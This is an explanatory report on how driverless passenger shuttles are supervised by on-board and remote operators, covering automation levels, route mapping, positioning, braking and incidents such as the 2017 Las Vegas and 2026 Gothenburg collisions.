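# Human oversight of driverless shuttles: on-board operators and remote control

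## What a driverless shuttle is and who can control it

A driverless shuttle is a small, low-speed passenger vehicle that drives itself along a mapped route, with or without staff on board. Most run on batteries, carry ten to fifteen people and serve a short loop or line with a few fixed stops. Cities and transport companies use them mainly for the "last mile", the gap between a station and a passenger's destination. An on-board operator is a trained person who supervises the shuttle from inside and can stop or drive it. A remote operator monitors, assists or drives it from elsewhere over a network.

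The services are modest. In Atlanta, the company Beep runs a free four-stop pilot line, about a mile long, between an entertainment district and a metro station (WSB-TV, *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets*, 2026). In Tampere, Finland, a 12-passenger vehicle feeds a tram line, and passengers must stay seated with their belts on (Tamminen, *Driverless robot bus*, 2026). In Leuven, Belgium, two shuttles run a 4-kilometre loop from the station, in the afternoons only (Connected Automated Driving, *Belgium's first autonomous public transport shuttles*, 2026).

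Newer designs are becoming too fast for the "low-speed" part of the definition. Awan (2025), in *Autonomous Holon Urban minibus launches in Hamburg*, gives a top speed of 60 km/h for a 5-metre vehicle with space for 15. Some writers also use "shuttle" for other kinds of driverless vehicle. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory (2025) uses it for the vehicles of KIRA, a German public transport trial, which drive at up to 130 km/h, and TÜV Nord's *Are things finally on the move?* (2026) uses it for the driverless taxis of the Google subsidiary Waymo. A safety result for "shuttles" may therefore come from a car on a fast road, where it needs far more distance to stop than a low-speed shuttle does.

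Many shuttles have no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. Fortune (2023) described one such vehicle on an island in San Francisco Bay, where an attendant could drive it with a hand-held controller if necessary. The makers expect the software to do nearly all the driving, and some models have two identical ends and can travel with either in front, so a fixed driver's seat would face backwards whenever the shuttle ran the other way. US federal safety standards are written for vehicles with ordinary driving controls, so a shuttle without them needs special permission to use the road. That is starting to change, at least for cars. The Star's *Some robotaxis in the US approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that federal regulators are clearing the way for driverless taxis without steering wheels and eventually, perhaps, without brake pedals.

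### Three ways to control one shuttle

The 2017 Navya Arma, a French shuttle, had all the forms of control in one vehicle. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a brief by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a minor collision in Las Vegas, describes it in detail. The Arma had 11 seats and standing room for 4. Its speed limit was 25 km/h (16 mph), and it normally travelled well below that. It carried 32,827 riders during a year on a 0.6-mile loop in the city centre, in the first US pilot to run a driverless shuttle in live traffic and open it to the public.

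Most of the time the shuttle drove itself. The on-board operator started it, the software determined when it was safe to depart, and the shuttle then followed a pre-programmed trajectory (the stored path and speeds for its route). It could not leave that path, even to get around a stopped vehicle.

To get past an obstacle, the on-board operator picked up a hand-held controller, switched the shuttle to manual mode, steered it round and back to its path, and then switched the automation on again. The controller was also used to load the shuttle onto a tow truck and to move it about the yard where the company stored it. Nevada law defines the driver of an autonomous vehicle as the person who causes the automation to engage, so the operator was legally the driver even while the software was steering.

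The third possibility was a control centre at Navya's headquarters in Lyon, some 9,000 kilometres away. Its staff could follow the shuttle's data and camera video at any hour, and the on-board operator could reach them by intercom. Navya could also have controlled the shuttle from there, but it never did, because the network delay would have made that unsafe. A service can therefore have a control centre whose staff never drive the shuttle.

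### Levels, limits and the safe stop

Engineers classify driving automation with J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights and signals. Its six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), grade how much of this task a system performs on a sustained basis. At Levels 1 and 2, the system supports a human driver. From Level 3 upwards, it performs the whole task and is called an automated driving system. In a shuttle, this is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates without a human.

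Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in what happens when they fail or reach the limit of what they can handle. A Level 3 system can rely on a human who is ready to take over, while a Level 4 system must on its own bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a standstill.

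Level 4 automation applies only within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. Level 5 would have no such limits. The Arma's Nevada licence illustrates such limits, although they were legal rather than technical. It allowed the shuttle only on urban streets and excluded complex urban environments, highways, residential areas and unmarked roads. It permitted driving in rain and darkness, but not in fog, snow or ice. The stored path restricted where the shuttle could go much more tightly than the licence did.

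Nevada's legal definition of the minimal risk condition includes the phrase "reasonable safe state". The word "reasonable" fits because other road users can still hit a stationary vehicle. The Las Vegas shuttle had been stopped for eleven seconds when a reversing truck hit it.

A vehicle's automation level does not determine who rides in it. The Leuven shuttles are Level 4 but still carry a safety officer. A vehicle's level can also change during a trip. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a Level 4 vehicle stays at Level 4 if a remote human advises it, but drops to Level 1 or 2 if that human has to drive it.

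### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

The vocabulary for the distant human is much less settled than the SAE levels. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, tried to fix it by asking where in the vehicle's software the human's input ends up. They divide that software into three stages:

- Sense: the software works out where the vehicle is, identifies the objects around it and predicts how they will move.
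- Plan: it chooses an action, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path for that action, then the speeds along the path.
- Act: a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Suppose a shuttle has stopped in front of a flattened cardboard box. A remote operator might tell it that the object is harmless, which is input to Sense, or approve a path round the box, which is input to Plan. Shi and colleagues call both of these remote assistance. The human supplies information, advice or permission, and the automated driving system still drives. In remote driving, the operator takes over the driving task by sending steering and braking commands directly to the controller or the actuators, at the Act stage.

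This test does not depend on the equipment at the operator's desk. A control centre could give its staff a steering wheel and pedals and still offer only assistance, so a photograph of someone at a wheel there is not evidence of remote driving. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The operator "drives" over the shadow on the screen, and the software treats this only as information about the object.

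A self-driving bus in Stavanger, Norway, is a clear example of assistance, though it is 8 metres long and not a small shuttle. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reports that the bus needs permission from its control centre to change lanes or overtake. Since 2021, German law has made this arrangement a formal role, the "technical supervisor" of a Level 4 vehicle, who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggest another, and who need not watch continuously. The vehicle must check every suggestion and refuse any that would put someone at risk. Germany regulates remote driving separately and has allowed it on public roads only since December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years.

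Remote assistance is not always the safer option, even though the automation keeps checking. Shi and colleagues point out that when an assistant tells the vehicle an area is drivable although the vehicle has detected something there, the advice can take the vehicle outside its operational design domain and lead it to ignore a real obstacle. The vehicle can then no longer avoid collisions reliably, so the assistant has to watch until the manoeuvre is over.

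Remote monitoring means watching the vehicle's status and video without influencing how it drives. Several earlier classifications treat it as a third form of remote operation, alongside remote assistance and remote driving. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of assistance or driving, because people watch effectively only when they know what they are supposed to detect and react to. That is a fair point about good practice, but the separate term is still useful because monitoring describes most of what Navya's staff did in Lyon, and someone who only monitors cannot stop the shuttle.

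Published descriptions often don't specify how much control remote staff have. Tamminen writes that professionals follow the Tampere buses in real time and "can intervene if needed", which could mean anything from a stop command to steering. Broadly, an intervention is any time a human overrides the person or system driving, and many test reports call this a disengagement. Shi and colleagues also cite a narrower class, "remote intervention", for commands that release the vehicle, stop it safely or switch off its automation without steering it. But they count a remote operator's decision to deactivate a defective vehicle as assistance, so it is unclear which category a stop command belongs in.

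Other terms are also used inconsistently. This report uses "teleoperation" for both remote assistance and remote driving, but some researchers use it only for remote driving, and SAE avoids it because its definitions vary. A United Nations discussion paper uses "remote management" to cover driving, assistance and monitoring, while Bogdoll and colleagues reserve it for jobs unrelated to driving, such as dispatching. Researchers also disagree about whether a remote assistant can tell the automated driving system that an object is a cardboard box. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that the assistant may identify the object but, strictly, cannot pass the answer to the system, because recognising objects is part of the driving task and the system has to perform all of it. Shi and colleagues accept such input as ordinary assistance.

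SAE's definition allows a "remote driver" to be inside the vehicle, provided that this person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. This arguably includes an on-board operator who drives an Arma shuttle with a hand-held controller. Most other definitions place the remote driver outside the vehicle. This report does the same, and calls anyone who drives from inside an on-board operator, whatever device they use.

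The table shows who does what in each mode. Remote assistance has no separate column because the automated driving system keeps driving while a human contributes to the tasks in the first two rows.

| | Shuttle drives itself | On-board operator drives | Remote operator drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who perceives | Automated driving system, through its sensors | Operator, by looking around | Operator, through video and vehicle data |
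| Who decides | Automated driving system, within its stored path | Operator | Operator |
| Who moves the wheels | Automated driving system | Operator, with the hand-held controller | Operator, with commands over the network |
| Who is the fallback | On-board operator, if there is one; otherwise the system's own safe stop | The same operator, with the emergency brake | The vehicle's own safe stop if the link fails, or an on-board operator |

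The bottom right cell matters most for replacing the on-board operator with a remote one. A remote driver cannot be the final safeguard, because a broken connection cuts off both the video and the driver's control. A system on the vehicle has to detect the loss and stop the vehicle safely, which is why Shi and colleagues include a safe stop on connection loss among the functions the vehicle may have to provide.

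### Where things stand in late 2026

Most services still keep a person on board. The Atlanta shuttles always carry an attendant who can take manual control, and Belgian and EU rules for now require a safety officer on board in Leuven. Singapore still had safety operators in September, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). A few services have removed that person. The Tampere buses began running without safety drivers on 24 June, according to Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026). Borrás (2026), in *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle*, reports that two shuttles run without a human monitor on the airport's grounds. The Norwegian road authority has also cleared the larger Stavanger bus to run without a safety driver, according to Sustainable Bus, although a helper who does not drive still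 travels with the passengers.

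## How a shuttle follows a pre-programmed route, and why it stops

The shuttle keeps to its stored path by comparing its position with a map, and it brakes when something is in the way. This way of driving causes many of the stops after which the shuttle cannot continue by itself. How often such stops happen largely determines whether a service can run without a person on board.

### Recording the map and fixing the path

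To prepare a route, a person first drives the shuttle along it manually while its sensors record the surroundings. The main sensor is lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes the process for a 13-week pilot that connected two residential communities, home to many older and disabled people, with a medical centre. Software merged the separate lidar scans, each a cloud of measured points, into one three-dimensional map of the streets. Map editors then drew the driving paths on it and aligned the result with an ordinary street map so that satellite coordinates would match.

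According to the NTSB, the Arma's lidars and cameras in Las Vegas recorded kerbs, road markings, stop lines, traffic signals, signs and buildings, as well as the slope and curvature of the road. Later, as the shuttle drove its loop, its systems continuously checked the objects they detected against the map for that spot.

Planners can remove some hazards by choosing the path. The Las Vegas routes had only right turns, which reduced conflicts with oncoming traffic. The stored speeds also affect risk. Zhong and colleagues' shuttle could reach 25 km/h but was limited to 18 km/h in service. According to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the bus company Nobina planned to slow its shuttles before the riskiest junctions on a route in Denmark and to program a stop wherever they had to give way.

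Developers can test much of this away from traffic. *Localization and Perception for Control of a Low Speed Autonomous Shuttle* (2024) describes preliminary work at Ohio State University for a 0.7-mile public route. The tests took place in a private car park and in a virtual replica of the route.

### Finding the vehicle's position

The stored path is useful only while the software can accurately locate the shuttle on it. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by metres, enough to put the shuttle in the wrong lane. To correct this, a fixed station at a known location measures the error in the satellite signals and sends corrections to the shuttle over the mobile network. This method, called real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning, reduces the error to centimetres. Zhong and colleagues' pilot needed its own station because no public one was nearby. The Arma used differential GPS, which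 also relies on corrections from a reference station.

Lidar provides a second, independent position. *Autonomous Last-mile Delivery Vehicles in Complex Traffic Environments* (2020) describes this method on small delivery vehicles, which use the satellite signal at start-up to retrieve the map. The software then runs the iterative closest point algorithm. It pairs the points in the live scan with the nearest points on the map, calculates the shift and rotation that bring the pairs closest together, and repeats these steps until the scan fits the map. The final shift and rotation give the vehicle's position and heading.

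Two further instruments track the shuttle's movement from one moment to the next. Wheel odometry estimates it from wheel speed and, on some shuttles, steering angle, while an inertial unit measures acceleration and rate of turn. Neither needs an outside signal, but small errors add up, and uneven roads make odometry less accurate. They can therefore stand in for the other methods only briefly.

The methods complement each other because they fail in different places. Lidar matching works less well when the street no longer looks like the map, for example because of new construction or a row of parked vehicles. It also works less well where there is too little to match. Zhong and colleagues found four-way intersections difficult for this reason, and their operators had to take manual control there when positioning became unreliable. Nobina expected trees to disturb lidar positioning on parts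 of its Danish route and planned to install posts with panels every 25 metres. Satellite reception often failed in one area of Zhong and colleagues' route, and more often in bad weather.

Poor positioning helped halt a Navya line in Trelleborg, Sweden, from November 2022 to April 2023, according to The Machine Record's *Trelleborg's Navya self-driving bus line stopped for about five months*, an entry in a register of incidents with automated machines. In its final report to the Swedish transport agency, the municipality wrote that the vehicle had difficulty establishing its position, which made it unsafe in traffic. The municipality also listed charging problems, and Navya's financial trouble left spare parts and repairers unavailable for a long time.

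More often, the shuttle stops suddenly on an empty road. When Zhong and colleagues' shuttle lost its satellite signal, the software could no longer reliably keep to the route and braked at once. A passenger who was standing to look at the scenery lost balance despite holding a support ring, and suffered minor injuries. A remote operator could not have prevented this, because the braking came without warning.

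### Detecting an obstacle and braking

The Las Vegas collision is a rare case with published figures for how a shuttle approaches an obstacle. The Arma had eight lidars, including two on the roof for an all-round view. According to Navya's incident report, the lidars detected the reversing truck at 45 metres. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres, and Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path. The NTSB gives the lidars' range as 40 metres under ideal conditions, which is less than the reported detection distance, and does not explain the difference in its brief.

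These distances allow an estimate of how hard the shuttle braked. A vehicle that slows steadily from speed v to a standstill over distance d has a deceleration of

a = v² / (2d)

The Arma began braking 27 metres before its programmed stopping point. Stopping in that distance from its permitted maximum of 25 km/h (6.9 m/s) would take nearly eight seconds, with a deceleration of about 0.9 m/s². The actual deceleration was lower because the shuttle normally travelled well below its maximum speed. From 15 km/h, for instance, it would need only 0.3 m/s². The software did almost all the braking. When the attendant pressed an emergency stop button, the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at less than 1 km/h.

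Because the speed in the formula is squared, a modest cut in speed greatly reduces how hard the shuttle must brake when an obstacle appears late. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Even if the brakes act instantly, a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h must decelerate at 2.4 m/s² to stop in time. At 18 km/h it must decelerate at 1.25 m/s², which is much easier on a standing passenger.

The detection system can both stop the shuttle needlessly and miss real obstacles. On Zhong and colleagues' route, the lidar-based system treated steam rising from manholes in cold weather as a solid object. Sometimes the shuttle braked and accelerated repeatedly until the operator drove it through by hand. It also stopped and waited at branches and roadside litter that did not block its way. On another occasion, the shuttle correctly stopped for a fallen traffic cone but then moved off and crushed it,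 apparently because the cone was in a blind spot. Making the detection less sensitive would reduce needless stops but increase the risk of missing a real obstacle.

Some people make the shuttle brake on purpose. In *Use case of Autonomous Vehicle shuttle and passenger acceptance analysis*, Kalda, Sell and Soe (2021) report that walkers and cyclists in a Tallinn park went too close to a Navya shuttle to test its brakes. There were no crashes, which Kalda and colleagues credit to the safety operators' attention.

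### Starting again

If the obstacle moves away, the shuttle can usually continue by itself, but junctions are harder. Zhong and colleagues' shuttle came to a full stop at some of them and could not restart, because its software could not predict what vehicles coming from the side would do. The operator had to judge when it was safe and press a button on the screen. Under Nobina's Danish plan, the shuttle would wait at every give-way point until the operator had checked the traffic and approved the restart, so it would need a person even in normal operation.

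Restarting after manual driving is riskier. The operator of Zhong and colleagues' shuttle had to bring it within three metres of the stored path and point it within 10 degrees of the path's direction before switching the automation back on. Even then, the restart could fail if the positioning had stopped working and the operator had not noticed. The shuttle then braked hard or turned sharply, and once it swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off the seat. Anyone who restarts a shuttle, on board or remotely, therefore has to know whether its positioning is working as well as whether the road is clear. This shuttle showed its positioning status on a display above the operator's head, which was hard to read while watching the road.

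### Why a parked van needs a human

If a van is parked half across the lane, a shuttle that cannot leave its programmed path must wait until the van moves. Zhong and colleagues report that their shuttle could not go round such an obstacle because it had no software to plan a new path while driving, and its sensors' range was too short to make the manoeuvre safe on a narrow street.

The second reason would remain even if the first were solved. The Arma's lidar has a range of 40 metres, which a car approaching at 50 km/h covers in 2.9 seconds. A shuttle moving at 10 km/h needs more than five seconds to cover the roughly 15 metres needed to pass a van. It could therefore pull out into a lane that its sensors showed to be empty and still meet a car head-on. A person can see further down the road, so in Las Vegas the attendant checked for oncoming cars. Without an attendant, a remote driver would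 have to do this.

Newer systems plan their own way around obstacles. One example is iseAuto, a shuttle that Tallinn University of Technology began developing in 2017 with Estonian companies. According to the university's project page, the second version is a minibus for speeds of about 20 km/h. It runs on Autoware.universe, an open-source driving system that handles lane following, obstacles and traffic lights. Separate safety controllers bring the vehicle to a controlled stop if a fault occurs. For overtaking, the researchers developed a path made of two S-shaped curves that suit the shuttle's steering, and tested it in detailed simulations before trying it on the vehicle.

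Three earlier iseAuto shuttles ran in ordinary traffic in a Tallinn business district for two months in 2020. They covered 2,500 kilometres and carried 514 passengers, with a safety operator on board. Wrongly parked cars stood on their planned path, but Kalda and colleagues write that the shuttles could easily pass obstacles and that nothing worse than a sudden stop resulted. They do not report how often the shuttles passed an obstacle or needed a person's help, so the pilot gives no failure rate. The project also tested a remote workstation from which a person could take over when a shuttle could not handle a situation.

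Software that can plan a path round a van still needs some human help. The Stavanger bus steers itself when overtaking, but a human must approve the manoeuvre. A one-second network delay would therefore only hold the bus up briefly, whereas in remote driving it could cause a crash.

A shuttle that can leave its path to pass an obstacle may also misjudge the space beside it, a risk that a shuttle avoids by waiting. In October 2025, the operating company Vy reported an incident in Gothenburg, Sweden, on a test drive with a bus of the same model. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* notes that Vy registered a damage claim and asked its software supplier how it could be sure that only obstacle avoidance was involved. Vy also asked whether it would be safe to continue after a lidar mount was replaced. The published documents do not describe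 what happened, so it is unclear whether the bus misjudged the space.

### When stopping is not safe

Automated shuttles normally stop when a situation is unclear, but stopping is safe only if other road users expect it and have room to respond. In Las Vegas, the truck driver saw the shuttle coming and assumed that it would stop at a "reasonable" distance. It stopped about 3 metres away, as programmed, and the truck reversed into it. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver's decision to back into the alley and expectation about the shuttle's stopping distance. Similarly, in Barkarby, Sweden, in September 2020, a car drove into an EasyMile EZ10 shuttle standing at a narrow spot in the road. The collision broke one of the shuttle's sensors, according to The Machine Record's *A car drove into a stationary Nobina self-driving bus at Kaptensvägen*. Nobina, which ran the service, blamed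 the other party.

In both cases the shuttle was already stationary, but in Gothenburg on 25 May 2026, the braking was part of the problem. The vehicle was an e-ATAK from the Turkish manufacturer Karsan, the same model as the Stavanger bus, with driving software from Adastec. It is larger and faster than a typical shuttle, but it also tends to brake when its sensors detect a possible conflict. Vy ran it for the transport authority Västtrafik, with a safety driver at the wheel. Västtrafik's *Gårda Autonom*, a page about the project's first test area, says that carrying passengers would require a less complex traffic environment. The project then moved to a route of about 2.6 kilometres in the city centre, where the bus drove without passengers from March.

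The collision happened about an hour after the first trip with passengers. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish transport agency released on 26 November. The bus was driving itself down Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus came the other way. The safety driver braked lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated system braked hard and brought the bus from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. A tram following about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h could not stop and hit the rear of the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, although some passengers chose to go to emergency care for a check.

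The bus slowed from 27 km/h (7.5 m/s) to a stop in 2.84 seconds, a mean deceleration of about 2.6 m/s². That is roughly three times the highest value that the Las Vegas figures allow for the Arma. If it braked steadily, the bus travelled about 10.7 metres before it stopped. Adding the 12-metre gap gave the tram just under 23 metres in which to stop. At its original speed, the tram would have covered 22 metres by the time the bus stopped, so its driver had only about three seconds to notice the braking, react and stop.

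Braking at the Arma's 0.9 m/s², the bus would have taken more than eight seconds and about 31 metres to stop, leaving the tram driver much more time. But a vehicle that always brakes so gently cannot stop in time for a person who steps out close in front of it. The software therefore has to distinguish early between an emergency and an oncoming vehicle that is passing close.

Vy concluded that the tram had probably been too close behind the bus, but acknowledged that such abrupt braking could have disturbed other traffic. Karsan, the manufacturer, held only the tram responsible. In a statement quoted in Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*, it said that the driving system had "functioned as designed" and that the tram had followed too closely.

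The Swedish transport agency nevertheless withdrew the test permit, Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July. The fullest account of the reasons is in magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026), which relies on the Swedish trade magazine Bussmagasinet. During the approval process, the agency had already found weaknesses in how the bus behaved in certain traffic situations and in how well the safety driver could intervene. Vy had made changes, but the agency concluded from the collision that the risks remained.

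Vy's risk assessment had covered this kind of situation. The safety driver was supposed to take control as the planned safeguard, but did not. Light pressure on the brake left the bus in autonomous mode, and once the hard braking began there were less than three seconds left. The safety driver would have had to recognise the danger before the system reacted to it.

Karsan's statement and the agency's decision can both be right. The software may have followed its rules exactly, and the tram may have been too close. But trams do follow closely in city traffic and need a long distance to stop, so a service on that street has to allow for them.

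Västtrafik has since dropped the city-centre trial and hopes to continue the tests in another form, according to Tu.no's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*. Its project leader, Per Nyrenius, said that traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the current technology. The collision did not change the Norwegian road authority's decision to let the same model run without a safety driver in Stavanger, where Vy is also the operator. Tu.no reports that the bus had by then driven there for more than three years, through junctions with traffic lights, roundabouts and a tunnel, typically at 40 km/h.

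## The operator on board: tasks, controls and failures

The on-board operator gets the shuttle moving again when it waits behind a parked van or stops at a junction it cannot handle. The operator also has to notice what the sensors miss, help passengers and stop the vehicle in an emergency. Many project teams expected the job to disappear soon and gave little thought to the seat, displays and controls it requires.

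### What the job involves

Much of the work has little to do with driving. According to the NTSB, the operator of the Las Vegas Arma received passengers, started each trip, requested stops at designated places, and opened and closed the doors. Under Navya's training booklet, the operator was also responsible for checking that the vehicle worked, reporting errors and damage, and keeping passengers and nearby pedestrians safe. A fire extinguisher and a first-aid kit lay under the seats, and if the doors were unusable, people could get out by breaking the central window with a hammer.

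The shuttle that Zhong and colleagues studied had a wheelchair ramp and hooks to hold a wheelchair in place during the ride. The hooks worked well, but passengers struggled to fasten them alone, especially the hooks behind them. Older and disabled passengers needed an operator on board, though some other riders were surprised to find one in a driverless vehicle.

Helping passengers takes the operator's attention away from the road. One trial in Hamburg usually had two people on the shuttle, one to look after the passengers and one to supervise the driving. Most services have one person do both.

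Singapore's operators work in vehicles that are closer to cars. The transport company ComfortDelGro uses five-seaters from the Chinese firm Pony.ai in the Punggol district, according to Malay Mail (2026). ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026) lists duties including watching the road and the vehicle's systems, taking manual control when required, checking the vehicle before and after each run, and recording anomalies for later analysis. In September 2026, CNA reported that Singapore's operators reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". They also have to learn to drive with the steering wheel on the left, since it is normally on the right in Singapore.

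### How often operators step in

The most detailed figures come from three trials in and around Hamburg. Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024), in *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, describe them for the German Aerospace Center:

- HEAT ran shuttles built by the engineering company IAV on a 1.8-kilometre ring in HafenCity, a new urban district with many pedestrians and cyclists. They drove at up to 25 km/h.
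- RealLabHH ran EasyMile EZ10 shuttles on demand in the narrow residential streets of Bergedorf, at up to 18 km/h.
- TaBuLa ran Navya shuttles on a fixed ring through the steep, cobbled old town of Lauenburg, also at 18 km/h.

Before interviewing the operators, the researchers rode along on 32 trips, a little over ten hours in total, and recorded 290 events. They noted how often the operator intervened and which events were time-critical. They also asked the operators how much mental effort the job took in general, on a scale from 0 to 150.

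| | HEAT | RealLabHH | TaBuLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides observed | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Manual interventions per hour | 6.4 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| Time in automated mode | 51% | 61% | 81% |
| Time in manual mode | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Time-critical share of events | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Mental effort (0–150) | 79 | 55 | 55 |

The shuttles spent the rest of the time at stops or standing still for other reasons. On average, the operator stepped in every two minutes in Bergedorf, every two to three minutes in Lauenburg and every nine minutes in HafenCity.

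HafenCity had the fewest interventions but the most manual driving. Time in manual mode works out to about 100 seconds per intervention there, 20 seconds in Lauenburg and 8 seconds in Bergedorf, probably because the shuttles needed different kinds of help. The EZ10 in Bergedorf could pass obstacles by itself, but it often needed the operator's clearance at a junction or after an abrupt stop. The HEAT shuttle in HafenCity and the TaBuLa shuttles in Lauenburg could not leave their stored path, so the operator had to drive them around badly parked vehicles by hand. The intervention rate alone is therefore a poor measure of workload, and HEAT's operators, who intervened least, reported the most mental effort.

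The percentages of time-critical events correspond to about 22 events in Bergedorf, ten in HafenCity and three in Lauenburg. They occurred every nine or ten minutes in Bergedorf and about every half-hour at the other two sites, although Lauenburg's three events on four rides are too few for a reliable rate. Most events were not dangerous. The average rating was below 2 at every site, on a scale from 1 ("not safety-critical at all") to 5 ("absolutely safety-critical"). But even a harmless event can require a quick response, and a remote operator has to be able to give one.

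All three trials ended in 2021, and newer software may need less help. Zhong and colleagues could not publish comparable figures for their US pilot because the manufacturer refused to disclose the operating data. The pilot's operators learned where the shuttle tended to have trouble and began to take control before it happened.

### The controls

The operator of the Arma had two emergency stop buttons, a touch screen and a hand-held controller. The stop buttons were on either side of the central window, opposite the doors. Each turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and switched on the hazard lights. The touch screen showed the route and the battery charge, among other things.

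The operator could steer only with the controller. Pressing a button marked "operator presence" put the shuttle in manual mode. The operator then had to keep a second button pressed while driving, because releasing it applied the emergency brake. Trains have a similar device, the dead man's switch, which stops the train if the driver faints or lets go. A "standby" button cut the propulsion. Returning to autonomous mode required pressing two buttons, which made it harder to do by accident. The controller also operated the doors, indicators and horn.

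The operator's controls differed across the Hamburg trials. HEAT's operators worked at a fixed station with camera screens, a joystick, and buttons for the lights, horn and ramp. In Bergedorf, the operator carried a joystick on a heavy box hung from the neck. In Lauenburg, the operator used an Xbox game controller, also on a neck strap.

In an emergency, an operator can press a stop button in one movement without preparation, but the button only stops the vehicle. The Arma's operator needed the controller to sound the horn or move the shuttle out of the way.

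### Eleven seconds in Las Vegas

On 8 November 2017, the Arma's first day of carrying passengers, a truck was reversing into an alley ahead of it. The shuttle detected the truck and slowed down by itself. It was carrying seven passengers and an operator who had driven 40-foot coaches for about three years. The operator pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution just before the shuttle stopped 3.1 metres from the truck. The software would otherwise have stopped it within another ten centimetres.

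The truck kept coming. The operator did not fetch the controller, which was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. He and the passengers waved at the truck driver, and the operator struck the window with his palm, hard enough to trigger a recording device on the windscreen. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit the lower left front of the shuttle's body. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

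The horn might well have prevented the collision. The truck driver told investigators that he had looked to the left, waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley, and turned back to the right only as his truck hit the shuttle. He could have heard a horn while looking the other way, even though he could not have seen the operator waving. The NTSB also mentions that the operator could have used the horn if the controller had been easy to reach.

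Moving the shuttle would have been harder. The truck closed a gap of about 3 metres in 11 seconds, averaging roughly 1 km/h, so the shuttle could have escaped by backing away at walking pace if the road behind it was clear. But the operator would have had to fetch the controller, restore the power that the emergency stop had cut, and switch to manual mode. He told investigators that he had considered manual mode but had very little time, and that it was not meant for emergencies. That restriction matched the policy of Keolis, the company that ran the service.

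The NTSB attributed the probable cause to the truck driver. The shuttle's operator was on board, but the controller was shut away, and the NTSB listed as a contributing cause that the operator was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Yet Keolis had told the federal road safety agency, when it applied to import the shuttle, that trained drivers would always be on board and in a position to take control if needed.

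Keolis then required operators to take the controller out of storage at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. That put the horn within reach, but an operator who wanted to drive out of danger would still have had to switch to manual mode first.

### A workplace added as an afterthought

Keeping the controller at hand also has a drawback, as the Hamburg trials show. In October 2021, Schrank and colleagues interviewed and surveyed nine operators, three from each site. The operators were aged 24 to 53 and had done the job for 6 to 40 months. They rated their workplace, how much they accepted and trusted it, and its transparency, meaning how clearly it showed them what the system was doing and why.

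| Average rating | HEAT | RealLabHH | TaBuLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Physical demands (1 to 5; higher is more demanding) | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Transparency (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Ergonomics scored below the midpoint of 3 at every site, and 40 of the 41 interview remarks about it were negative. None of the workplaces had been part of the original vehicle design. The shuttles had no proper seat for the operator, and the passenger seats did not face the screens and controls. Operators in Bergedorf and Lauenburg complained that they had to stand all the time because they could not see all the traffic when seated. One in Bergedorf compared the constant turning between displays to a ballet performance. One in Lauenburg often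 touched the emergency call button by accident with an elbow or shoulder, which could cause a false alarm.

Some of these problems affect safety directly. Bergedorf's operators gave the shuttle clearance on a touch display beside the door, so they had to turn to use it and might take their eyes off the road while approving a manoeuvre. Schrank and colleagues recommend placing a clearance button in the direction the operator has to check. The joystick box in Bergedorf was always within reach, unlike the controller in Las Vegas, but its weight strained the neck and shoulders, and the operators rated its suitability 3 out of 5. Lauenburg's game controller also hung from the neck, and all three operators there rated it 5, so a wearable controller can work if it is light enough.

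TaBuLa's much higher scores for transparency and trust are difficult to interpret. Its operators liked nearly every part of their equipment, but they had also been doing the job for 29 months on average, compared with 8 at HEAT and 6 at RealLabHH. One operator said that learning the system had taken three months. With three people at each site, the study cannot separate the effect of good displays from that of long practice. It also relied on operators' own reports and did not measure reaction times or errors, so it cannot show whether a better workplace led to safer supervision.

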